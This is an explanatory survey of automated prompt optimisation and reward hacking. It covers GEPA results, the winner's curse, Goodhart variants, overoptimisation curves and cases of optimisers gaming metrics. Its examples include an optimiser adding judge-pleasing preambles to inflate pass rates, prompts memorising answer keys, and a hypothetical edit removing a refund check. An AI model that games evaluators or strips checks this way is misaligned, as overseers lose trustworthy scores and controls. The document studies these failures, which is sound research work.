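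*Naive Prompt Optimization* (Chang and Chen, 2026) keeps a single prompt instead of a population, and an optimiser model repeatedly revises it after reading rollouts. This method matched or beat GEPA with fewer rollouts, and its advantage grew with a stronger optimiser model. Chang and Chen suggest that elaborate search partly makes up for weak reasoning by the optimiser model. GRPO did better than either prompt optimiser on some interactive games. Chang and Chen call their results preliminary.

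Zhou and Cheng separated writing prompts from fully validating them. Their method came out ahead in seven of ten comparisons while fully validating 20 prompts to GEPA's 30. However, a win by either of their two variants counted, so they had two chances in each comparison.

### Searches that find nothing, or make things worse

GEPA needs enough rollouts to improve on its starting prompt. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), 15 of 21 GEPA runs with a budget of 250 calls returned the five-word starting prompt unchanged. With 1,000 calls, only 5% of runs did, and the average score was 4.8 points higher.

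More calls don't always solve the problem. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an attempt to make Qwen3 8B endorse users' actions about as often as people do. The metric compared the model's verdict on each case with that in one human response. GEPA used about 8,000 calls without accepting any revisions, perhaps because one person's verdict is very hard to predict from a general instruction.

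A bad starting prompt can be worse than a small budget. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave GEPA a defective starting prompt for GSM8K, and accuracy fell from 23.81% to 13.50%. Their method, VISTA, reached 87.57% from the same start. VISTA writes labelled hypotheses about what is wrong before it rewrites anything, and it sometimes restarts at random. The model could evidently solve the problems, and GEPA had failed to find what was wrong with the prompt. GEPA chooses by validation score, so the new prompt presumably scored no worse than the old one on the validation tasks.

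In *p1* (2026), the model was about as accurate with GEPA's prompts as it was unoptimised on a mixture of reasoning benchmarks. The paper sums this up as "GEPA memorizes, p1 generalizes", although GEPA did better than p1 on IFBench.

All four of these papers present a competing method, and researchers rarely tune a rival's method as carefully as their own. GEPA did improve maths accuracy in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), raising a DeepSeek model's score on held-out MATH-500 problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. Some of the gain came from stating the expected answer format, such as exact values instead of decimals, which turned near misses into correct answers. The result comes from one optimisation run.

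### A test on separate topics

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test of whether gains carry over to new tasks. In its system, an orchestrator agent plans the work and sets the report's structure, and a researcher agent searches a fixed collection of news articles for evidence. Both agents used GPT-5.4, and GEPA could rewrite both system prompts, with GPT-5.5 as the optimiser model.

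The metric rewards correct answers with good citations:

$$R = g\,(0.25\,\ell + 0.30\,r + 0.30\,f + 0.15\,n)$$

Here $g$ is 1 if the report contains the right answer and 0 if it doesn't, so a report with a wrong answer scores zero. The other terms range from 0 to 1 and measure whether the links exist in the collection ($\ell$), whether the cited pages are relevant ($r$), whether they support the specific claims ($f$), and whether the citations have correct numbers ($n$). LLM judges decide $r$, $f$ and the borderline cases of $g$. GEPA's optimiser model received each term separately, along with the judges' reasons for marking down the weakest citations.

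GEPA optimised the prompts using 24 training tasks on 12 topics and 24 validation tasks on 12 other topics. After 240 rollouts, it ended with seven candidates, including the starting prompts. The winner raised the validation score from 0.672 to 0.874, a gain of 0.202. On 500 held-out tasks covering a further 254 topics, the score rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 (95% confidence interval 0.051 to 0.107).

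Lumer and colleagues repeated the whole optimisation twice with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices:

| Run | Validation gain | Held-out gain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 | 0.123 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 | 0.160 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 | 0.034 |
| Average | 0.213 | 0.107 | 0.106 |

The held-out gain was statistically significant in every run, so the optimiser found something that worked on new topics. But on average, the held-out gain was only half as large as the validation gain.

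The winning system from the first run scored higher than the original on 287 of the 500 held-out tasks and lower on 147. Some of the worst losses came from a new rule to put the answer first. The optimised system sometimes gave a definite wrong answer where the original had hedged, and its score dropped to zero. It also used about 32% more tokens per question because it retrieved more text.

### The memorised answer key

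Lumer and colleagues found that the first run's winning prompts had sections, with headings such as "Known Benchmark Facts", that listed training questions with their answers and source addresses. These sections took up 52% of the orchestrator's prompt and 39% of the researcher's. This is not very surprising, because GEPA's usual instruction is to save specific facts from the examples. The equivalent at the support desk would be a list of last month's order numbers with the refund each customer received.

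The answer key can hardly explain the inflated validation score, because it listed answers to the training questions and the validation questions were on different topics. Lumer and colleagues also checked whether the key helped on the 24 training questions themselves. On those questions, the winner beat the starting prompts by 0.090, about the same as on new topics, and both versions got 92% of the answers right.

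On 96 newly written questions about the training topics, the gain was 0.071 for topics whose answers appeared in the key and 0.154 for the others, so if anything the key reduced the gain. Some of its entries didn't match the correct answers.

This is limited evidence about memorisation in general. The agent already answered about 22 of the 24 training questions correctly with the starting prompts, so the key could add only about two answers. A key could raise the score a great deal if an agent seldom finds the answer by itself and the same questions recur. Lumer and colleagues expect more pressure to memorise in narrow domains where the same names and facts recur, and a shop's support desk is one such domain.

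### Why the winner looks better than it is

If the key didn't inflate the validation score, the cause may be luck in the selection, as Lumer and colleagues think. Their figures make it possible to check this.

Suppose all seven candidates were equally good. Scores on individual tasks had a standard deviation of 0.292, so an average over 24 tasks has a typical error of

$$\frac{0.292}{\sqrt{24}} \approx 0.060$$

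If the candidates are equally good, their scores differ only by luck, and the optimiser picks the luckiest. The highest of seven independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.35 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.060, the winner would therefore look about $1.35 \times 0.060 \approx 0.08$ better than it is, an overestimate that statisticians call the winner's curse.

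The independence assumption isn't quite right, because all seven candidates are tested on the same tasks and a hard task lowers all their scores. The held-out results imply a correlation of about 0.4 between two prompts' scores on the same task. Allowing for that reduces the expected exaggeration to about 0.06.

The measured gain was 0.123 larger on the validation tasks than on the held-out ones, because the winner scored 0.093 higher on the validation tasks and the starting prompts scored 0.030 lower. Selection explains roughly half of this difference. The other half is about the size of the ordinary error in comparing any two prompts on 24 tasks, so it needs no other explanation.

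Using four times as many validation tasks would halve the exaggeration. A longer search would increase it. Under the same assumptions, the best of fourteen equally good candidates would appear about 0.10 better than it is. Chen saw something like this on LiveBench-Math, another set of maths problems. Tripling the search budget raised the validation score and lowered the test score, leaving the two scores 21 points apart on one model and 13.5 on the other.

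Selection can't explain every gap, though. Chen's largest was on IFBench, where the winning prompt for GPT-4.1 mini scored 96.7% in validation and 51.5% in the test. The search chose among 20 candidates using 30 tasks. Even with the most variation possible for task scores between 0 and 1, the luckiest of 20 candidates would score only about 17 points too high on average. Most of the 45-point gap must have another cause, probably that the validation tasks were easier than the test tasks.

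The choice of validation tasks can also affect which prompt wins. Chen tried three validation sets for Qwen3 8B on AIME:

| Validation set | Validation score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| First 15 problems in the list | 73.3% | 46.0% |
| 15 problems at random | 66.7% | 55.3% |
| All 45 problems | 55.6% | 53.3% |

The first 15 problems led to a prompt that did slightly worse in the test than no optimisation (47.3%). The full set gave the most accurate estimate, but its prompt was no better than the one from the random 15.

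*Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem* (2025) reports a similar loss with a different search method. Accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.80 on the reasoning tasks that guided the search, and from 0.20 to 0.50 on the test tasks. The starting prompt scored twice as high on the first set as on the second, so the sets can't have been equally hard.

### What the optimiser needs to be told

The rules that helped on new topics were fairly ordinary. Under the new prompts, the agents had to put the answer first, give each claim its own citation, check that the cited page supports the claim, and cite only pages in the collection. Lumer and colleagues suspected that the optimiser model found these rules because the feedback listed each fault separately.

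The test varied only the metric and its feedback. Each version was used in two optimisation runs, and all the resulting prompts were then scored with the same standard metric on 120 held-out tasks.

| Feedback to the optimiser | Validation gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|
| Itemised, with fine-grained scores | +0.118 | +0.075 |
| Itemised, with scores on three levels | +0.150 | +0.079 |
| Itemised, with every output scored three times | +0.109 | +0.059 |
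| One overall score | +0.040 | −0.021 |

Without the itemised feedback, the held-out gain disappeared. Finer or repeated scoring didn't increase it, although repeated scoring made the two runs more alike.

This seems to differ from the result of Melcer and colleagues, whose optimiser did about as well with false answers in its feedback as with true ones. General advice probably helps more with a logic puzzle than with a research report, where a low overall score could come from a dead link, an irrelevant page or an unsupported figure.

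Each version was run only twice, and Lumer and colleagues describe the averages as directional. One of the two single-score runs produced no improvement to accept, so the negative average comes from the other. That run's drop of roughly 0.04 on 120 tasks could easily be chance. The experiment is decent evidence that using a single score produced no gain here, but only weak evidence that it did any harm.

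Lumer and colleagues also tested whether a person could skip the search and write the rules by hand. A version of the winning prompts without the answer key gained 0.047 on 100 held-out tasks, compared with 0.083 for the full version. With so few tasks, neither the 0.047 gain nor the 0.036 difference between the versions is statistically significant. They call the shorter version hand-written, but its rules came from the optimiser's output. A person could have written these rules down, but the test doesn't show that anyone would have thought of them without the search.

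All these gains are in a score that LLM judges helped to set. One of the researchers labelled 48 citations without knowing the judges' verdicts, and the judge for factual support agreed with those labels in 80% of the usable cases. It was too lenient in seven of its nine mistakes. Claude Opus 4.8, a judge from another company, scored the improvement higher than the original judges on the same tasks (0.129 against 0.069), but this comparison covered only twelve tasks. The study covers one research system and one collection of news articles.

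### New services and new models

*AdaGEPA* (2026), which changes how GEPA chooses the feedback it learns from, also tests whether gains hold on tasks further from the training set. The system had to keep track of what users wanted in conversations with various services. With half the rollouts, AdaGEPA's prompts beat GEPA's by 7.7 points on new conversations with services from the training set, and by 5.2 points on services outside it. About two thirds of the advantage therefore carried over to the new services. In further experiments, the gap between the two methods narrowed as the budget grew.

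People may also need to use a prompt with a new model. Agrawal and colleagues took prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B and used them unchanged with GPT-4.1 mini. The average score rose by 9.0 points. It rose by 12.2 points with prompts GEPA had written for GPT-4.1 mini, and by 6.1 with TextGrad's prompts. Chang and Chen also found that their prompts worked on other models, especially those in the same family.

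*Beyond the Answer* (2026) used GEPA to optimise prompts for DeepSeek-V3.2 and then tested them on three other models, with less encouraging results. The scores are consistent with tests of 36 questions each. In algebra, the optimised prompt got five more questions right than a simple hand-written prompt on DeepSeek, and between one and seven more on the other models. On GPQA, it gained one question on DeepSeek, one on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none on the other two. A hand-written prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning beat GEPA's on both tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in algebra with GLM 5. A difference of one or two questions means little on tests this small, but a developer who changes models would be wise to compare the optimised prompt with a plain one.

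## When does a rising score stop tracking the goal?

Star ratings may rise on new tickets even if customers aren't getting better help. New customers, like earlier ones, enjoy getting refunds they aren't owed, so the shop's ratings would also improve on held-out tickets. Whether the help improved depends on how the metric's errors relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours.

Most of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers call the metric the proxy reward and the intended goal the true reward. A policy is whatever determines the system's outputs, such as a model with a particular prompt.

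### Four versions of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can make a metric stop tracking a goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart happens when the score equals the goal plus some random error, because choosing high scores also means choosing lucky errors. The winner's curse among Lumer and colleagues' seven candidates is a case of this. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the size of the effect. If the goal $G$ and the error $Z$ are independent and normally distributed, and the error averages zero, then a candidate with score $s$ has an expected goal value of

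$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid s] = \mu + (s-\mu)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average candidate's value. Suppose the shop's candidate prompts differ in true quality with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the error in each score has a standard deviation of 0.06. The fraction is then 0.2, so a prompt that scores 0.10 above average is probably only about 0.02 better. But it is still better. Under these assumptions a higher score always means a higher expected value, so optimisation disappoints without doing harm.

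Whether a rising score keeps tracking the goal depends partly on how the metric's error is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that Goodhart's law has only a weak effect when the error is normally distributed. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large true gains, the metric and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores.

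In extremal Goodhart, the metric tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not outside it. APE's search on TruthfulQA is an example. When a model tries to answer a question, a truer answer is usually more useful, but the search pushed truthfulness so high that the model was answering "No comment", which is truthful but not useful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the change is sharp. A developer can discount a score for noise, but data from ordinary answers won't show where the metric stops tracking the goal.

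Causal Goodhart happens when an action changes the relationship between the metric and the goal. One example is the step that sends rating forms only to happy customers, which raises the average directly. The optimiser model could also make a subtler causal mistake in its diagnosis. Simple problems at the shop might lead to both short replies and five-star ratings, and the model might then add an instruction to be brief to the replier's prompt. Testing would probably remove that instruction, because brevity alone wouldn't raise ratings, but would keep the rating-form edit because it does raise them.

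Adversarial Goodhart involves someone with different goals. If the replier starts making exceptions to protect its rating, some customers will learn to threaten it with one star. Manheim and Garrabrant also include the cobra effect, named after a (possibly untrue) story about people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. Like the cobra breeders, an optimiser may raise the metric by a route its owners never considered. The rating-form edit could therefore count as causal or adversarial, depending on whether one treats the optimiser as the shop's own tool or as a separate agent. The categories overlap in practice, and one prompt can have several of these problems at once.

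### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offer a formal definition. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true reward of a policy $\pi$, and $\hat{J}(\pi)$ its average proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$\hat{J}(\pi) < \hat{J}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi) > J(\pi')$$

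After the shop's prompts were optimised, its star ratings rose while the auditor's grade fell. The prompts before and after optimisation are therefore enough to make the ratings and the grade a "hackable" pair, meaning that a change in prompts can raise the first while lowering the second.

A proxy can leave something out and still be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that cleans a house with three equally important rooms. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, a house with fewer clean rooms never scores higher. If it counts only the attic, a house where only the attic is clean scores higher than one where only the bedroom and kitchen are clean.

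Such cases disappear once the set includes every policy, with randomised ones among them. Skalse and colleagues prove that an unhackable proxy must then either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same value. The proof is simplest for policies that can toss a weighted coin at the start:

1. Take a policy that both rewards rate best and one that both rate worst. (If no policy topped both rankings, the pair would already be hackable.) Mixing the two in different proportions gives every value in between.
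2. For any other policy $\pi$, find the mixture that matches its true reward and the mixture that matches its proxy reward.
3. If those mixtures differ, the mixture halfway between them beats $\pi$ on one reward and loses to it on the other, so the pair is hackable.
4. In an unhackable pair the two mixtures must therefore coincide for every $\pi$, which means that the rewards rank all policies alike.

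Prompt search doesn't quite fit this theorem. With a fixed model and a length limit, there are only finitely many prompts, and Skalse and colleagues show that any finite set of policies has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, as long as at least two of the policies behave differently. This result is weak reassurance because it guarantees only that some such proxy exists, not that star ratings are one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a limit of 1,000 tokens still allows $10^{5000}$ prompts, and star ratings are hackable if they rank even one pair of those prompts in the opposite order to the true reward. If the shop sends a random share of its tickets to each of several prompts, it is mixing policies again, and the coin-toss argument applies.

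Optimising a hackable proxy will not necessarily do harm. The definition does not depend on how large the misordering is or whether any search would find it. It also covers policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which hardly matter. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a different threshold. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this the less strict definition. At the shop, a fall in the auditor's grade from 0.76 to 0.70 would count as hacking, but a rise to 0.80 followed by a fall to 0.77 wouldn't, although the shop would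 have done better to stop earlier.

### The overoptimisation curve

Gao and colleagues measured how a true reward rises and then falls as optimisation against a proxy continues. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer and then optimise a language model against it. Asking people at every stage would have cost too much, so the team used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead, and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models on those labels, optimised against the proxies, and tracked the gold model's score.

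The two optimisation methods were reinforcement learning, which changed the model's weights, and best-of-$n$, which drew $n$ answers from the unchanged model and kept the one with the highest proxy score.

To measure how far behaviour had moved from the original policy $\pi_0$, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$d = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

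The KL divergence of the new policy from the old one is the average of the logarithm of the ratio between each output's new and old probabilities, taken over outputs $y$ that the new policy produces. It is zero if nothing has changed, grows as the new policy favours outputs that used to be rare, and becomes infinite if the new policy produces something the old one never could. For best-of-$n$, it is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.2 for eight draws and 5.9 for a thousand.

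The gain in gold score fitted these two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = \sqrt{d}\,\big(\alpha - \beta\sqrt{d}\big) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = \sqrt{d}\,\big(\alpha - \beta\log\sqrt{d}\big)$$

The fitted constant $\alpha$ governs the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss. In the best-of-$n$ formula, the gold score peaks at $\sqrt{d}=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that, while the proxy score rises throughout. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. They attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, because the answers moved away from those the proxy was trained on.

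More preference data and larger proxy models gave better gold scores. Penalising KL divergence had about the same effect as stopping early. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same gain, so $d$ is a poor way to compare methods.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods with no separate reward model, though a quadratic in $\sqrt{d}$ fitted about as well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also accounts for the amount of data. With $N$ preference comparisons and a divergence budget of $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log N, K\}}$. A budget much beyond $\log N$ risks overoptimisation, and going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles the useful budget. The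 proof assumes independent, normally distributed rewards, but the formula also closely fitted the results of experiments with language models.

None of these experiments optimised prompts. Prompt search might follow a similar curve, but one new instruction can change behaviour abruptly, so a developer shouldn't count on a smooth rise and fall.

### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation that covers most of this. An evaluator compresses a complicated goal into a score, so very different behaviours can earn the same score. At the shop, a refund the customer was owed and one that broke the refund rules might both earn five stars. Optimisation then amplifies whichever high-scoring behaviour is easiest to produce. When developers repair the evaluator, the model adapts to the repaired version, and the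 two may settle on shared blind spots, a process Wang and colleagues call co-adaptation.

They sort reward hacking into four levels, shown here with invented examples from the support desk:

| Level | What the system exploits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Surface traits that accompany high scores | Longer and warmer apologies |
| Representation | Shortcuts the evaluator can't tell from real work | The checker gives a plausible policy reason without using the order details |
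| Evaluator | The judge's own biases | Replies adopt phrases an LLM judge favours |
| Environment | Tools, tests or records behind the score | Only happy customers receive the rating form |

The scheme is useful for sorting cases, but some related claims are too strong. Wang and colleagues present hacking as the inevitable result of optimising a compressed goal. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, objects that a single number can rank the outputs of a particular task well, so compression alone doesn't show that hacking is inevitable. The hypothesis is also meant to explain why hacking gets worse as models become more capable. But Gao and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter policy overoptimised no more than a 1.2-billion-parameter one. They compared only those two sizes, however, and thought neither policy could deliberately manipulate its evaluator.

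Hacking can also arise from the way developers combine scores. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained models with one reward for correct answers and another for short ones. Each reward was reasonable alone, but when the team added them together, a small model learned to give a wrong answer in eight tokens, because brevity was much easier to achieve than correctness. Their remedy rewards brevity only when the answer is correct. On a 4-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of problems solved within four attempts from 22.0% to 58.1%. These were weight-training experiments, but prompt optimisers use combined scores too. Lumer and colleagues' metric for research reports applies a similar rule, giving no credit for good citations if the answer is wrong.

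### A bound on the proxy gap

Wahi puts weight training, best-of-$n$ selection and prompt optimisation into one framework. In symbols, the proxy gap of a policy is

$$g(\pi) = \hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

Wang and colleagues subtract the other way round, so their gap has the opposite sign.

On any single output the proxy is wrong by some amount, positive or negative. Suppose all these errors lie within an interval of width $M$. Then, whichever method changed the policy,

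$$|g(\pi) - g(\pi_0)| \le M\sqrt{\frac{d}{2}}$$

The gap is the average error, so it changes only when probability moves from some outputs to others. If a fraction $t$ of the probability moves, the average error can change by at most $Mt$. By Pinsker's inequality, $t$ is at most $\sqrt{d/2}$.

With $M = 1$ and $d = 0.02$, the gap can change by at most 0.1. At $d = 2$ the bound reaches 1, but the gap couldn't change by more than that anyway, so the bound is useful only for small changes in behaviour. It also limits only the additional disagreement, so a proxy that was badly wrong at the start can remain so.

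The bound only limits how large the gap can be, so a policy that moves further can have a smaller gap. Wahi shows this with three outputs, each with a true reward of 0. The proxy correctly gives the first and third outputs 0 but wrongly gives the second 1.

| Policy | Probabilities | Distance $d$ | Proxy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Larger change | 0.700, 0.150, 0.150 | 0.280 | 0.150 |
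| Smaller change | 0.333, 0.400, 0.267 | 0.013 | 0.400 |

The larger change is about twenty times the smaller one by this measure, but it reduces the gap because it moves away from the overrated output. The true reward is 0 throughout, so the example shows only that distance can't rank policies by how much they exploit the proxy.

If one set of policies contains another, its largest possible gap is at least as large as the other's. Allowing the shop's optimiser to edit the workflow as well as the prompts therefore can't lower the largest possible gap, although the optimiser may never find the policy that produces it. Wahi doesn't rank weights, selection and prompts in general, because nobody has shown that the policies one method can reach always include those of another.

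### A short edit can be a large change

To use the bound, a developer has to limit how much behaviour changes. Limiting how many words an optimiser may edit doesn't do this.

Suppose the optimiser adds six words to the replier's prompt: "Resolve doubts in the customer's favour." The share of conversations with an improper refund rises from 5% to 60%. Considering only whether the conversation includes such a refund, the divergence is

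$$0.60\log\frac{0.60}{0.05} + 0.40\log\frac{0.40}{0.95} \approx 1.14$$

The full divergence can't be smaller than the two-group divergence, because sorting outputs into two groups can only hide differences between them. With $M = 1$, even a divergence of 1.14 would allow the gap to change by as much as 0.76. But a page of new advice about courier delays might not change any refund decisions.

Limiting the edits in each round doesn't limit the total change over the whole search, because many small edits can accumulate. A developer also can't bound the total KL divergence by adding up the divergences from one round to the next, because KL divergence, unlike an ordinary distance, doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. Measuring KL divergence directly requires the probabilities of whole outputs, which the provider of a hosted model may not supply. Wahi still considers edit limits useful because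 they can reduce how much evaluation-specific information enters the prompt in one round.

Workflow edits can make the bound useless. If an optimiser deletes `verdict.passed and` from the shop's code, the system can pay refunds that the checker has rejected, which was impossible before. Any nonzero probability of such a payment makes $d$ infinite.

### Five outputs, step by step

Wahi's numerical example shows a proxy that works well at first and then fails. A system can produce five outputs:

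| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy reward | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | +0.52 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | +0.90 |

This proxy tracks the true reward closely on the system's ordinary outputs. Their correlation, weighted by the starting probabilities, is 0.93, because the two badly overrated outputs appear only 4% of the time.

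Now draw $n$ outputs and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. The table is already in order of proxy reward, so let $F_i$ be the chance that a single draw is output $i$ or one above it in the table. The winner is $i$ or lower-scoring only if all $n$ draws are, which has probability $F_i^n$. The chance that $i$ itself wins is therefore

$$q_n(i) = F_i^{\,n} - F_{i-1}^{\,n}, \qquad F_0 = 0$$

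For eight draws:

1. The cumulative probabilities are 0.5, 0.8, 0.96, 0.995 and 1.
2. Their eighth powers are 0.0039, 0.1678, 0.7214, 0.9607 and 1.
3. Subtracting each from the next gives the chances of winning: 0.0039 for a, 0.1639 for b, 0.5536 for c, 0.2393 for d and 0.0393 for e.
4. The average proxy reward is $0.45(0.1639) + 0.80(0.5536) + 0.92(0.2393) + 1.00(0.0393) \approx 0.78$.
5. The average true reward is $0.50(0.1639) + 0.90(0.5536) + 0.40(0.2393) + 0.10(0.0393) \approx 0.68$.

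The same calculation for other numbers of draws gives:

| Draws | Chance of c | Chance of d | Chance of e | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 44% | 13% | 2% | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 55% | 24% | 4% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 49% | 40% | 8% | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 64 | 7% | 65% | 27% | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| 256 | 0% | 28% | 72% | 0.98 | 0.18 |

Up to eight draws, selection mostly replaces a and b with c, which has the highest true reward. After that it replaces c with d and e. The true reward then falls while the proxy keeps rising, so someone watching only the proxy would have no reason to stop. With 64 draws, the true reward has lost almost half its peak value but is still slightly higher than at the start, so this wouldn't yet count as hacking under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, though it would with 256 draws.

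The errors span an interval of width 1, so $M = 1$. With eight draws, $d$ is 1.11, and the bound limits the change in the gap to at most 0.75. The actual change is 0.10.

Wahi tries a second proxy that overrates a, the worthless output the system already produces half the time. Selection now lowers the true reward immediately, to about 0.003 with eight draws. This more harmful error is also closer to the starting policy, with a divergence of only 0.69 for producing a every time, compared with 5.30 for producing e every time.

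Wahi models a limited prompt change as a single adjustable setting that shifts probability along a fixed direction. Under the first proxy, this restriction keeps the system from settling on output e, and the true reward ends at 0.60. Under the second, the true reward falls to 0.04. Real prompts may not behave like this setting, since an instruction could ask for output e directly. The example is exact arithmetic on invented numbers, so it shows what can happen but not how often.

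### When the true reward doesn't fall

An imperfect proxy doesn't always lead to a decline, because one that scores every output too high by the same amount still ranks them correctly. For example, an LLM judge that scores every reply 0.1 too high creates a proxy gap of 0.1, but the optimiser will choose the same prompts as it would with a perfect judge. It therefore helps to track how the gap changes during optimisation, as well as its size.

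A judge that ranks individual outputs correctly can still lead a prompt optimiser to pick the worse prompt, because the optimiser compares average scores. Suppose the judge's score is the square of the true reward, which keeps all outputs in the right order. One prompt always earns a true reward of 0.6, so its judge score is 0.36. Another earns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.5 on both measures. The optimiser picks the second prompt, although its true average is lower. Best-of-$n$ selection on a single ticket would not have this problem, because it compares individual outputs.

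A proxy's errors also do no harm if they affect only outputs the system can't produce. Suppose ordinary code blocked d and e in the first version of the five-output example. The proxy would still score b and c slightly too low, but it would rank the three remaining outputs correctly, and drawing more outputs would raise the true reward steadily towards 0.9.

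## What exploits have these loops found?

Reward hacking can happen without any change to a model's weights, an effect researchers call in-context reward hacking. Two experiments in 2024 demonstrated it with models that repeatedly revised their own text. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) started with 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of a model acted as judge, scoring the essay from 1 to 10 against a rubric and suggesting changes. Another copy acted as author and rewrote the essay, and the two repeated this for five rounds. The team also hired 23 human graders to apply the same rubric. Three graders scored each version, and none saw two versions from the same series of edits.

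When GPT-3.5 both wrote and judged the essays, the scores it gave rose well above the human scores, which fell after the last revision. Both sets of scores kept rising only on the rubric's grammar and punctuation item. GPT-4 also scored its essays too high, but by less, and the human scores for its later essays were still rising.

To find the cause, Pan and colleagues gave each essay to a copy of the GPT-3.5 judge that hadn't seen the earlier rounds, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. They also varied how many earlier rounds the author and judge could see. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was clear when both models saw the same number of rounds, but not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. The team suspects that a shared history leads the author and judge to misread the rubric in the same way. A prompt optimiser that scores every output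 in a fresh call should mostly avoid this problem, though not any bias that the judge brings to every call.

In the other experiment, Alexander Pan and three co-authors had a model repeatedly revise tweets to get more engagement from simulated readers, and they report that the tweets became more toxic. This was a side effect, because the score didn't cover toxicity, whereas the essay judge gave inaccurate scores for the quality it was supposed to measure.

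Both experiments revised single pieces of text within a conversation. Wahi points out that a misleading explanation in such a loop may spoil one answer, while a misleading instruction in a shared prompt can affect a whole class of later answers. However, people can read the shared prompt and restore an earlier version.

### The judge's vocabulary

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) gives the most detailed account of exploits in persistent prompts. It describes several months of running prompt optimisers in production, mostly for contract review, with ten sets of test cases.

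In the compliance tasks, an agent decides whether a contract clause breaks a policy, quotes the offending words and explains its decision. An LLM judge compares the explanation with one written by a human reviewer. The optimiser changed the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of terms the judge scored highly. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at identifying faulty clauses.

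A held-out set scored by the same judge wouldn't reveal this exploit. Wahi could recognise it because the compliance tests had separate scores for finding the problem and explaining it.

The size of the exploit is less certain. Wahi also describes this kind of judge failing an agent that gave a valid reason, only because a standard phrase was missing. Some of the original failures were therefore probably the judge's mistakes, and the preamble may have corrected them. Precision doesn't measure how good the explanations were, and the report gives no human grades for them. The two pass rates, 23.1% and 80.0%, also seem to cover different cases. Among sets of up to 100 cases, only a set of 65 could produce both rates, and none of the ten has 65.

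### Prompts that are stricter than the task

Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026), in *PrefPO*, measured a milder kind of gaming that they call prompt hacking. Their optimiser, also called PrefPO, gives a model two outputs and asks which one better meets the written requirements. A second model call rewrites the prompt that produced the losing output. A variant, PrefPO-Minimal, also tells the second call to change as little as possible.

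The team compared these methods with TextGrad on 148 writing tasks with requirements that code can check, such as a minimum number of sentences. GPT-4o wrote the responses and GPT-5 rewrote the prompts. Each task had its own prompt, so the comparison left out GEPA and MIPROv2, which optimise a single prompt for all inputs.

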